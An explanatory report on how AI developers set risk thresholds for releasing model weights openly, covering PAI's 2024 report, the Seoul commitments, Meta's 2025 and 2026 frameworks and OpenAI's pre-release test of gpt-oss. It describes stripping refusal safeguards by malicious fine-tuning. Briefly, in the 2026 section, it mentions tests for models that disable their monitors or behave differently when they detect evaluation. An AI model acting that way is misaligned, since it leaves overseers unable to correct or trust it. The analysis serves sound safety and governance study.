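# Risk thresholds for deciding whether to release an AI model's weights openly

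## What the Partnership on AI asked in 2024

A risk threshold for open release is the likelihood and severity of harm beyond which a developer will not publish an AI model's weights. The weights are the numbers, often many billions, that a model acquires in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights file and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and offer access through a website or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. Others release the model as an open-weight model by putting the file online for anyone to download, run and modify.

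In July 2024, Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang wrote that nobody had yet set out risk thresholds for releasing model weights openly. Their report, *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, was written for the Partnership on AI (PAI), a non-profit whose partners come from industry, universities, civil society and the media. PAI uses "open foundation model" to mean a large model that others can adapt to many tasks and whose weights are openly available. Open release was already common by then. The Stanford AI Index Report 2024 counted 149 new foundation models in 2023, of which 65.7% were open, up from 33.3% in 2021. PAI repeated these figures in April 2024.

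### Why an open release cannot be undone

A company that hosts its own model can still restrict it after release. If users find a way to extract instructions for a weapon, the company may discover this in its logs, and it can tighten a filter, suspend accounts or take the model offline. It loses these options once other people have copies of the weights. *Deployment Corrections*, a plan from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) for handling incidents with advanced models after release, leaves open models out of its scope because such restrictions are "largely unenforceable" there. A developer that stops hosting the weights still cannot shut down the systems that other people have already built with them.

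Monitoring fails for a similar reason. Many open models run on fairly cheap hardware, and a person who runs one at home sends no requests to the developer's servers.

Safeguards are also weaker on open models. Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, but this training changes the same weights that everyone downloads, so users can undo it by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. A filter or watermarking step outside the weights is even easier to remove, because users can run the model without it.

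Closed models can also be misused. Srikumar and colleagues point out that users can get around their safeguards with clever prompts or, where the company allows it, by fine-tuning, and that weights can leak. But a closed model gives its developer more ways to respond. The developer can also decide to publish the weights later, which can't be undone. Waiting means going without the benefits of open models, which *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists as innovation, competition, transparency and a wider distribution of decision-making power. The developer therefore needs a way to tell, before release and from tests alone, when the danger outweighs these benefits.

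### The workshop and the July report

On 11 April 2024, the Partnership on AI met with GitHub, the code-hosting company, and 50 experts from industry, academia and civil society to ask how to reduce the harm from open models "without hindering their accessibility". The organisers wanted to look beyond the release decision to everyone who handles a model afterwards, including those who fine-tune it, host it or build applications on it. Most of the July report follows that plan, dividing 15 measures between the original developer and these later groups. The developer is mainly or wholly responsible for data filtering, licences and evaluation before release, while the developer, hosting sites and application builders share responsibility for incident reporting.

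The release decision itself comes up near the end, in a passage on next steps. Srikumar and colleagues describe pre-release evaluation as a young science and name three things that somebody needed to identify:

- the categories of models that warrant additional evaluation;
- the types of evaluation that those models require;
- the specific outcomes that signal a severe risk and should give a developer pause.

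"Outcomes" here most naturally means test results, not harms that have already happened. The items depend on one another. A list of dangerous models is of little use without a test to run on them, and a test can't guide a release decision until someone has decided which score is too high. Srikumar and colleagues wrote that thresholds that may weigh against open release "are not yet articulated". Their wording was mild throughout, and a developer could pause over a result and still release the model.

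### What governments and companies promised in Seoul

In the same sentence, Srikumar and colleagues added that the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024 had made shared thresholds for frontier models (the most capable ones) a priority for industry and government. This is roughly right, but it treats two documents with different promises as one.

On 21 May 2024, 16 AI companies agreed to voluntary commitments, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, that set out the thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". If no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all. That promise is firm, but each company sets its own thresholds, with input from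 governments "as appropriate". It may define them by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting of use or other factors, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has crossed them. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum at the time, *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, welcomed the agreement but noted that where the thresholds lie is crucial and hard to write into a commitment.

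A day later ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union signed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They "plan to collaborate" with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds at which the risk would be severe without mitigation, with the "ambition" of having proposals ready before the French summit. They named helping non-state actors to obtain chemical or biological weapons and evading human oversight as two capabilities that could pose such risks. The phrase "shared risk thresholds", which PAI took up, comes from the UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, and not from the ministers' statement. In the press release, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, distinguished the companies' promise to establish thresholds beyond which they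 "won't release their models" from the countries' promise to work together on where risks become severe.

Neither document has a separate rule for open weights. The companies' text mentions weights only in the context of protecting unreleased ones from theft. Its notes define "frontier AI" but not "deploy", although publishing a model's weights would count as deployment on any ordinary reading. This mattered in practice because Meta, Google, IBM and Mistral AI all signed, and PAI's report lists all four as providers of open models. The companies also promised to go ahead only if residual risk, the risk left after safeguards, stayed below the threshold. Applied strictly to an open release, that should mean counting only safeguards that withstand attempts to remove them, though the commitments do not spell this out.

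By the French summit in February 2025, the emphasis had shifted, with speakers talking more about AI's benefits than its risks, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The institute counts 20 signatories to the commitments. Many companies did publish frameworks, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve of them, found their commitments vague.

### PAI's own advice

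PAI had already come close to a threshold of its own. In October 2023 it issued *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), a set of 22 voluntary guidelines for developers, which apply in greater or smaller number according to how capable a model is and how widely the developer means to release it. The top capability class is "paradigm-shifting or frontier". To decide whether a model belongs there, the website for *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* offers four questions:

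- Does the model enable significantly more advanced capabilities than the current state of the art?
- Does it use parameters or computing resources that greatly exceed current standards?
- Does it show evidence of self-learning beyond that of current AI?
- Does the provider let it execute commands or act directly in the real world through released interfaces or applications?

A developer does not have to answer yes to all four. For models in this class, PAI recommended that developers "initially err towards staged rollouts and restricted access" and consider open release only after they are confident in how they manage the risks.

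Srikumar and colleagues cite this advice in a footnote to the sentence about missing thresholds, and describe it as suggesting "capability thresholds in addition to compute". That description is generous. Three of the questions compare a model with whatever is current, so a model that would have counted as frontier one year is ordinary the next, however dangerous it may be. The question about real-world action concerns what the provider's interface allows, which hardly matters with open weights because anyone who downloads the model can connect it to a browser or a command line. That question is also very broad, since the July report notes that developers were increasingly building foundation models into agents that would carry out complex tasks across applications. None of the questions comes with a test or a score. They only separate models that call for caution from those that do not,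 which partly addresses PAI's first item but not the other two.

In November 2024 PAI expanded the guidance to include a checklist for advanced models with open weights, *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* explains that public comments had persuaded PAI that responsibility extends beyond the original developer. The checklist repeats a suggestion from the July report that developers should hold open models to "a higher bar" in evaluation than proprietary ones, because developers can do less after releasing an open model. It also suggests deliberately fine-tuning the model to maximise its tendency to misbehave, then observing the results. This answers the question about types of evaluation, at least in outline, but the checklist does not specify how high the bar should be.

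PAI published two companion checklists for frontier models, one for restricted access and one for models a company uses only in its own products. It published none for frontier models with open weights. It advised developers to wait before releasing such models, and the only condition it gave for release was "adequate safeguards".

### What a threshold can measure

People use "threshold" for limits on different quantities, which is part of the difficulty. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes compute, capability and risk thresholds by what they measure and by their role in regulation.

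A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is useful because the developer can calculate that number before running any test. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the trade-off in choosing a threshold, at a time when frontier models used about 10^25 operations. A threshold of 10^26 would cover only models with novel capabilities that are difficult to predict. At 10^25, models may already have dangerous capabilities, while 10^24 would be the most cautious choice but could burden developers unnecessarily. Better data, new architectures and more efficient algorithms can also make a model more capable without more compute, so Koessler and colleagues accept compute only as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination. A compute threshold can therefore help with PAI's categories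 but not its outcomes.

Capability thresholds concern what a model can do, such as whether it can guide a novice through a difficult step in growing a pathogen. Developers can test for this before release, and Koessler and colleagues regard a capability threshold as a legitimate trigger for additional safety measures. However, the test does not measure how many people would try to misuse the capability, what other obstacles they would face, or how much damage they would do if they succeeded.

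One could also set the limit directly on outcomes, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money lost. This measures what people care about but doesn't account for probability, and almost any technology could contribute to a thousand deaths in some scenario. A developer who waited for the outcome to occur would also be too late to withhold the weights. Koessler and colleagues treat outcomes as the severity component of a risk threshold, not as a separate kind of threshold.

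A risk threshold also accounts for likelihood. It might state that the yearly chance of an attack that kills more than a thousand people must not rise by more than a fixed amount. Koessler and colleagues apply this definition strictly and do not count the risk categories in the EU's AI Act as risk thresholds, because their boundaries do not refer to likelihood and severity. Of all these limits, a risk threshold comes closest to the question a developer faces. It is also the hardest to apply, because someone has to estimate the probability of events that have rarely or never happened. In practice, a capability threshold often serves as a proxy.

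### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools, which are the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues made this idea central to the debate on open models, using pre-existing technologies as their baseline. For example, if a search engine already yields the same dangerous information, a model that repeats it adds little risk.

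*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises the six steps of Kapoor and colleagues' method. The analyst specifies the threat, estimates the risk that exists without open models, and assesses the defences that exist without them. The analyst then presents evidence of how much risk the release adds, analyses how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. When Kapoor and colleagues compared earlier studies of misuse with this list, they found that the studies had covered different steps under different assumptions, which explained a good part of the disagreement between them.

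In its 2024 comments to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Partnership on AI argued that special restrictions on open models make sense only where those models pose risks beyond those of closed models. Comparing open models with closed ones isolates the effect of openness. A developer with a threshold needs to measure the effect of the release as a whole, by comparing the model with the broader baseline of everything already available.

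Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 attacks of some kind are attempted each year, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success with existing tools. The expected number of successes is 0.01 a year, or one a century. A new model would raise each attempt's chance of success to 3 in 10,000, and its developer has decided not to add more than 0.01 expected successes a year.

| Baseline | Chance of success before release | Chance after release | Added successes per year | Within the limit of 0.01? |
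|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tools only | 1 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 0.02 | No |
| Existing tools and a model already released | 2.5 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 0.005 | Yes |

Both rows show the same model. In the top row it adds 100 × (3 − 1)/10,000 = 0.02 successes a year and fails. In the bottom row it adds only 0.005 and passes, because another developer has already released a model that raises the chance to 2.5 in 10,000.

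There is a good case for this result, since withholding the model in the bottom row would prevent one success in 200 years, and a developer can fairly ask what that would achieve. But the earlier model added 0.015 and would have failed the test, so one careless release makes the next easier to justify. A series of releases can also add up to a large increase even if each one passes.

The verdict also depends heavily on the inputs. If the true chance with the new model were 2 in 10,000 instead of 3, the model in the top row would be exactly at the limit. If instead a free download drew in new attackers and doubled the attempts to 200, the model would add 0.05. Estimates of such small probabilities are unlikely to be accurate enough to tell these cases apart. Kapoor and colleagues concluded in 2024 that existing research could not adequately characterise the marginal risk of open models for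 several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends the comparison but reports that most evaluations still do not make it systematically.

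## Developers' published release criteria and their critics, 2025 to 2026

Of the companies that promised in Seoul to publish thresholds, Meta was the best known for open models. It had tried to set itself apart from rivals by releasing the weights of its Llama models, starting in February 2023, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). Meta (2025) published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, shortly before the French summit. In the accompanying announcement, *Our Approach to Frontier AI*, Meta called open-sourcing AI "not optional", but one of the framework's three risk levels is labelled "do not release".

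### How Meta's first framework worked

Meta starts with the outcomes it wants to prevent and works backwards. An outcome qualifies if it meets four criteria. Meta must be able to trace a plausible path to it and simulate part of that path. The harm must be large, devastating and potentially irreversible. It must be "net new", meaning that nobody can cause it today at that scale, at that cost or with that level of skill. And the harm must be immediate or beyond remedy. Six outcomes are in scope:

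- automated compromise, from start to finish, of a corporate-scale network protected by best practice;
- automated discovery and exploitation of critical zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that defenders do not yet know about) in popular, well-secured software;
- widespread economic damage through long-running fraud and scams on a large scale;
- the spread of known medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill;
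- the spread of high-impact biological weapons, equivalent to known agents, to highly skilled people;
- the development of high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities.

For each outcome, Meta describes one or more threat scenarios, which are essential parts of the path to that outcome. In one scenario for the fourth outcome, small groups with little or moderate skill can consistently carry out complex laboratory protocols. Meta then lists capabilities a model would need to make this possible, such as reproducing a complete protocol and interpreting images or datasets. Meta tests for these capabilities during training. If the model performs well enough, Meta then tests whether it would enable the scenario itself.

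Meta uses the results to assign the model one of three risk levels. A moderate-risk model gives no significant uplift towards any scenario, and Meta may release it. A high-risk model gives significant uplift but doesn't enable a whole scenario. Meta will not release it externally and limits access to a core research team while trying to reduce the risk to moderate. Meta stops developing a critical-risk model, which would "uniquely enable" at least one scenario and whose risk Meta cannot mitigate in the planned deployment setting.

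Meta defines a uniquely enabling model as an "essential controlling factor", meaning that the scenario would not occur without it. It chose this strict test to avoid ascribing too much risk to a capability that might never lead to harm. Even a model that meets the test may not stay at the critical level, because a scenario covers only part of the path to an outcome. Meta pauses development and looks for other barriers further along that path. If it finds any, it adds them to the framework as new scenarios and reassesses the model, which can lower its rating to high. A remaining barrier does make the outcome less likely, but this process also lets Meta redraw the critical threshold after a model has crossed it.

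Meta's framework contains no numerical thresholds. Meta explained that the science of evaluation was not robust enough to measure uplift definitively, so experts would weigh the evidence and senior staff would approve the final assessment. Estimates of rare attacks are so uncertain that a precise number could easily have implied more certainty than the evidence supported. Without numerical thresholds, however, an outsider who reads Meta's test results can't work out which risk level they imply.

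### Objections to the first framework

The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, asked in the week of publication whether a model would still "uniquely" enable an attack if another model, or a small team of human experts, could do the same. Read literally, Meta's definition implies that it would not, so two equally dangerous models could each escape the critical level because the other exists. The baseline for the high level has a similar weakness, because the comparison group in Meta's uplift studies may use textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. Each release can therefore raise the baseline for the next one.

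The Center for AI Policy also objected that a model had to possess every enabling capability to meet the threshold, so a model that helped with only one important step would not meet it. This is a fair reading of the critical level but less fair to the high level, where significant help with a key task is enough to block release.

The boundary between high and critical is doubtful because Meta includes cost in its definition of "net new". Suppose an attack costs $1 million today and a model reduces the cost to $600,000. This looks like uplift, which belongs at the high level. But a group with $700,000 could carry out the attack only with the model, which makes the model uniquely enabling and places it at the critical level. The same argument applies to almost any saving in time or money. The distinction matters little for the release decision, since Meta would withhold the model either way,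 but it matters more for whether Meta must stop developing it.

Meta also set a very high bar for its cyber outcomes. The first requires a fully automated break-in to a fully patched network with multi-factor authentication. Many organisations have weaker defences, and a model that could break into all of them would not necessarily produce this outcome.

Meta describes its mitigations in little detail, and they suit hosted models better than open ones. Its examples are fine-tuning, filters and response protocols for misuse, sanctions screening with geographical blocking, and staged release. Only fine-tuning changes the weights, and users can undo it. Meta promised to test the robustness of its mitigations only on models it was not considering for external release, which left out the models for which robustness mattered most.

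Finally, the framework covered only misuse by people, which the Center for AI Policy found strange at a time when experts expected AI agents to become a major trend. The center also pointed out that no US law required Meta to keep its promises. California's SB 53 has partly changed that by allowing fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. However, violations are harder to prove when a framework is vague, and according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

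### The 2026 version

The second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, is dated 7 April 2026. Meta announced it the next day in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which describes it as "more rigorous". The main test is now whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, that is, be a material factor in it.

| Level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
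|---|---|---|
| Moderate (from 2026, "moderate or lower") | No significant uplift: release | No substantial contribution to any scenario: deploy |
| High | Significant uplift, but no scenario enabled: do not release | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario: deploy only with mitigations |
| Critical | Uniquely enables a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk: stop development | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment would uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk: develop with mitigations |

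Meta's new labels drop "stop development" and "do not release", and according to its change log, every level now permits the company to proceed once it has validated sufficient mitigations. The default has therefore changed from stopping until there is a solution to continuing on condition of having one, but this is a smaller change than the new labels suggest. In 2025 Meta already planned to reduce a high-risk model to moderate risk, and it could resume work on a critical one after finding adequate safeguards. In 2026 it still may not deploy a high or critical model until mitigations have brought the risk down to "moderate or lower".

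High and critical are now easier to tell apart, because critical mainly concerns danger during development, before any release. The old "uniquely enable" test remains in the second route to the critical level, which applies when Meta can't mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context". A model's level can therefore depend on how Meta plans to release it. A model might be critical if Meta proposes to publish the weights, because users can then remove the filters, but only high if Meta proposes to keep it on its own servers. This is sensible for open weights because it steers the most dangerous models towards closed release.

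Meta's framework has changed in ways that bear on other objections. It now includes loss of control, meaning that people lose the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and cannot feasibly regain it. Meta tests, for example, whether a model can disable its monitors or behave differently when it detects an evaluation. The first cyber outcome used to require a break-in to a network with the best available protection. The network now needs only security typical of its kind, but the outcome must also include large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.

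Meta has also partly fixed the baseline. An outcome now counts as net new if people cannot achieve it without general-purpose AI, even if an earlier model already made it possible. In the glossary, however, the comparison group in an uplift study still has access to existing AI models, which fits poorly with the new definition.

### Numbers and tests for open release

Meta now gives some numerical thresholds. Its cybersecurity testing begins with simple "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must find a hidden piece of text by exploiting a weakness. Meta scores these by pass@10, the probability that the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. A model that stays below 75% in every category remains at "moderate or lower". One that reaches 75% in any category is provisionally high, and Meta will not deploy it until harder tests are complete. This first threshold is quite sensitive.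 If each attempt at a challenge had the same independent chance of success, a chance of about 13% would be enough to reach it, since 1 − 0.87^10 is roughly 0.75.

The harder tests decide the final rating. A high result could be, for example, a model breaking into a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off any standard alerts, or producing working code that exploits a critical vulnerability in popular software. Srikumar and colleagues had asked for specific outcomes of this kind in 2024, though Meta offers these as examples.

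Meta applies the same levels to open and closed models, but it tests a model more severely if it may publish the weights. It normally rates models before applying safety mitigations. For a possible open release, it also trains the model further in the dangerous domain to estimate the upper limit of its capabilities, which is essentially the kind of malicious fine-tuning test OpenAI ran in August 2025. When Meta checks the mitigations on such a model, it assumes that an attacker can retrain it, whereas for a closed model without a fine-tuning service it assumes that an attacker can only send prompts. If Meta later opens a model it first released as closed, it must update the model's preparedness report, the public account of its tests, mitigations and reasons for deployment.

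This is the clearest rule for open weights in either version. It doesn't specify how much data or computing power the extra training should use, although Meta promises to report the time and resources it spends drawing out a model's capabilities.

The biological criterion fits open release less well. For a model above "moderate or lower", Meta's illustrative standard is that it refuses or safely answers at least 80% of the questions in BioTIER, a test of dangerous biological requests, and at least 40% under a "typical adversarial attack portfolio". Meta does not specify whether that portfolio includes fine-tuning. If it does, an open model would have to keep refusing after someone had trained it to comply, which is a demanding test. If the portfolio includes only clever prompts, a pass would show very little about what people could do with the weights. Meta may raise the percentages where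 the deployment context increases the risk.

### Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark

Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a home computer with a single graphics card, on 10 August 2026. The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports Meta's statement that it evaluated the model before release under its own framework for open-weight models, but gives no risk level. It is unclear whether Meta published a preparedness report for Glimmer.

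Meta may not have been obliged to publish such a report for Glimmer. It promises these reports for "Frontier AI", which a model qualifies as either by its capabilities in the dangerous domains or by using at least 10^26 operations in training. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, a model of Glimmer's size would need an implausible 560 trillion or so tokens to reach that figure. Its general abilities are also modest. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* gives it 6 on an index where the median for open models of similar size is 12. A general index can't rule out a dangerous skill in one domain, but the decision to release Glimmer's weights was probably easy.

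Meta first released Muse Spark, its larger model, as a closed model. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, the company judged the remaining risk acceptable for use within Meta AI, its own assistant. In the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026), Meta could not rule out that version 1.1, without mitigations, reached the high level in both the chemical and biological domain and cybersecurity. It released the model after concluding that several layers of mitigation had reduced the risk to "moderate or lower".

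On the day of Glimmer's release, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 would follow "soon". Protections that run on Meta's servers would not cover copies of the model run elsewhere. If version 1.2 is about as capable as 1.1 in the dangerous domains, Meta would have to show either that the mitigations inside the weights are enough on their own, even against retraining, or, through further testing, that the model is below the high level without mitigations.

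### Other developers' thresholds

Readers have to infer what most other developers' frameworks imply for open weights. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced models, compares twelve developers' frameworks on nine elements, from capability thresholds to accountability, but open release is not among them. METR finds capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, but not in those of NVIDIA and Cohere, both of which release open models. The thresholds that METR quotes from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI do not distinguish between open and closed release.

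Basing a threshold on a model's safeguards may do no harm if the model is hosted, but it can make the threshold meaningless once the weights are public. One of xAI's deployment criteria is that the system answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry. This measures safeguards that a person with the weights can remove, so a good score offers little reassurance about an open release.

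NVIDIA comes closer to the issue. It scores risk as likelihood × severity × observability, and publishing weights affects how much of a model's use a developer can observe. But this scoring method doesn't include a threshold for withholding a model.

Developers' promises to protect model weights from theft imply a stricter rule for releasing them. METR finds such commitments in eleven of the twelve frameworks, with stronger protection for more dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind, for example, recommends substantially stronger security at one capability level because unrestricted access could help a threat actor build more powerful models. A developer that must protect a model's weights for this reason cannot consistently release them to everyone. But nobody has to draw this inference, and a company could argue that its security rules apply only to models it has chosen to keep closed.

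Developers also measure risk against different baselines. Google DeepMind measures uplift against a world without generative AI, and OpenAI measures help with biological and chemical threats against the tools available in 2021. Neither baseline changes when a competitor releases a dangerous model. Amazon compares its models with existing tools and publicly available research, so its baseline can rise over time. The fixed baselines are more cautious for open-weight releases.

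### Outside assessments

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* assigns scores to the same twelve developers. A team at SaferAI, a research organisation, drew up 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. The researchers scored each framework from 0 to 100% on every criterion and gave firm promises more credit than phrases such as "may consider". These are the results for developers that have released open weights:

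| Developer | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| Meta (2025 framework) | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 17% |

The second column covers how companies set thresholds. Meta does relatively well there because it describes the outcomes it wants to prevent, and its score of 22% for defining how much risk it will accept is the highest of the twelve companies. No company states that limit as a combination of probability and severity, as a risk threshold in the strict sense requires. xAI gives a severity figure, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks, but no probability.

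The team acknowledges that the scores are low partly because its standard is demanding. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would reach only 54%. The scores also measure what companies have written down, so a developer can do well with a threshold set far too high, or badly despite careful work that it keeps private. AI Lab Watch, which looks at conduct more broadly, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Some individual judgements are also disputable. The team found that no company set a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, which is hard to reconcile with xAI's limit of 1 answer in 20.

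Developers may drop thresholds they have published. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the company removed them from the final version in August 2025. According to the SaferAI team, Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities.

A larger gap is that some developers that release open weights had no framework to score. By the time of the assessment, Mistral AI and Zhipu AI had signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework, and Alibaba and DeepSeek had done neither.

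The SaferAI team also wants thresholds to include a safety margin, because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, published by Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, in the same month as Meta's first framework, offered companies and governments principles for setting such thresholds. Meta's 2026 procedure has a margin of sorts, since it rates a model provisionally high in cybersecurity until harder tests rule that out. The case for a margin is strongest with open weights, because the developer cannot withdraw them.

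## OpenAI's worst-case test before an open release, August 2025

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The larger one has about 117 billion parameters and fits on a single data-centre graphics card. Before the release, OpenAI trained private copies of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and measured how dangerous they had become. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this test, which used malicious fine-tuning.

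### Why the released version is the wrong one to test

Developers of earlier open models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. This measures the model as released, but an attacker can retrain it. One of OpenAI's biology tests, Gryphon Free Response, asks for long answers about the stages of making a biological weapon. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained copy scored higher than human experts, who score about 20%.

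*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of difference the safety gap. It scores a model by multiplying the share of dangerous requests the model answers by its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of related knowledge. The gap is the rise in that score when the model's safeguards are removed. Suppose a model gets 70% of the knowledge questions right. If it answers 10% of dangerous requests with safeguards and 90% without them, its score rises from 0.07 to 0.63, a gap of 0.56. For a model that gets only 40% of the questions right, the same change in behaviour produces a gap of 0.32.

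Dombrowski and colleagues found that the gap widened with model size in both Llama 3 (1 to 405 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion). The formula suggests that this happens because larger models know more and refusal training leaves much of that knowledge in place. Tests of the released version therefore become more misleading as models improve. The measure is crude because most of the knowledge questions are harmless. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no benchmark that paired realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, and publishing one could be a security risk. They also found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed.

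### What OpenAI tested and what it left out

OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). OpenAI rates a model "High" if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. In biology, that means giving novices enough help to create known biological threats.

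According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the unmodified larger model was below High in all three categories. OpenAI then ran the worst-case test only in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues left out self-improvement because the model was not close to High there and had already been trained extensively on software and research tasks, so they thought a little more training was unlikely to help. They based this on judgement rather than a test result, although OpenAI did try a non-refusing copy on self-improvement tasks.

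OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar computing budget, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. It acted as this attacker, using its own best training methods. It trained one copy of the model on biology problems with a web browser, and another on capture-the-flag hacking challenges. OpenAI also trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability.

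### Whether the model reached the High level

OpenAI compared the retrained copies with o3, a closed model it had already rated below High, so a copy that scored below o3 was probably below High as well. OpenAI was treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. The table shows how the biology copy did on OpenAI's four main tests.

| Test | Expert score | Against o3 | Against open models |
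|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response: long answers on making a biological weapon | about 20% | Lower | Within the margin of error of DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking |
| Tacit knowledge: practical know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% (experts' most common answer) | One point higher | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA: finding errors in published lab procedures | 54% (80th percentile) | Lower | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
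| TroubleshootingBench: finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Lower | Significantly better than all three |

The model card ranks o3 first on tacit knowledge too, but its figures come from the final release, while Wallace and colleagues used a near-final version. On further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the retrained copy did about as well as o3 on average. Its main weakness was in finding errors in lab procedures, where it stayed below the experts even after extra training to improve that skill.

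OpenAI had also reduced the hazardous biology in the model's original training data, a safeguard that should be harder to undo than refusals. This safeguard seems to have had little effect. The model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data OpenAI had not cut in the same way.

The extra training improved the copy's cybersecurity skills very little. On professional-level hacking challenges, its improvement was within the margin of error, and it still scored below o3. OpenAI also tested whether models could carry out an attack from start to finish on five simulated computer networks, and none succeeded without hints. The copy's failures were mostly general ones, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge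 to score 75% on the professional-level challenges. They thought this might be feasible for a well-funded attacker searching published code for weaknesses, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the model had not reached High in either domain. The conclusion holds only for the methods OpenAI tried. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their specialist training data was limited and their tools were simple, and that an attacker might gain more by putting back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

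### How much the model added to existing open models

OpenAI could not intervene after an open release, so it gave more weight than in earlier releases to what gpt-oss would add to existing technology. Although the model was below its threshold, OpenAI therefore also asked whether it would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. For cybersecurity, OpenAI compared the model only with o3.

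The retrained copy of gpt-oss was the strongest open model on average in biology, but the comparison favoured it because OpenAI had not retrained the other open models or given them the same tools. In a fairer comparison, which used the unmodified gpt-oss without a browser, another open model already scored at or near the same level on most tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk but would not significantly advance the frontier.

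OpenAI's baseline for comparison changed during testing. At first it compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and on SecureBio's tests the retrained copy scored about 3 to 5 points higher than that model with a browser. OpenAI added Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking to the comparison after other developers released them, and it cites both as confirmation that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. If OpenAI had released gpt-oss earlier, it would have looked like a larger advance.

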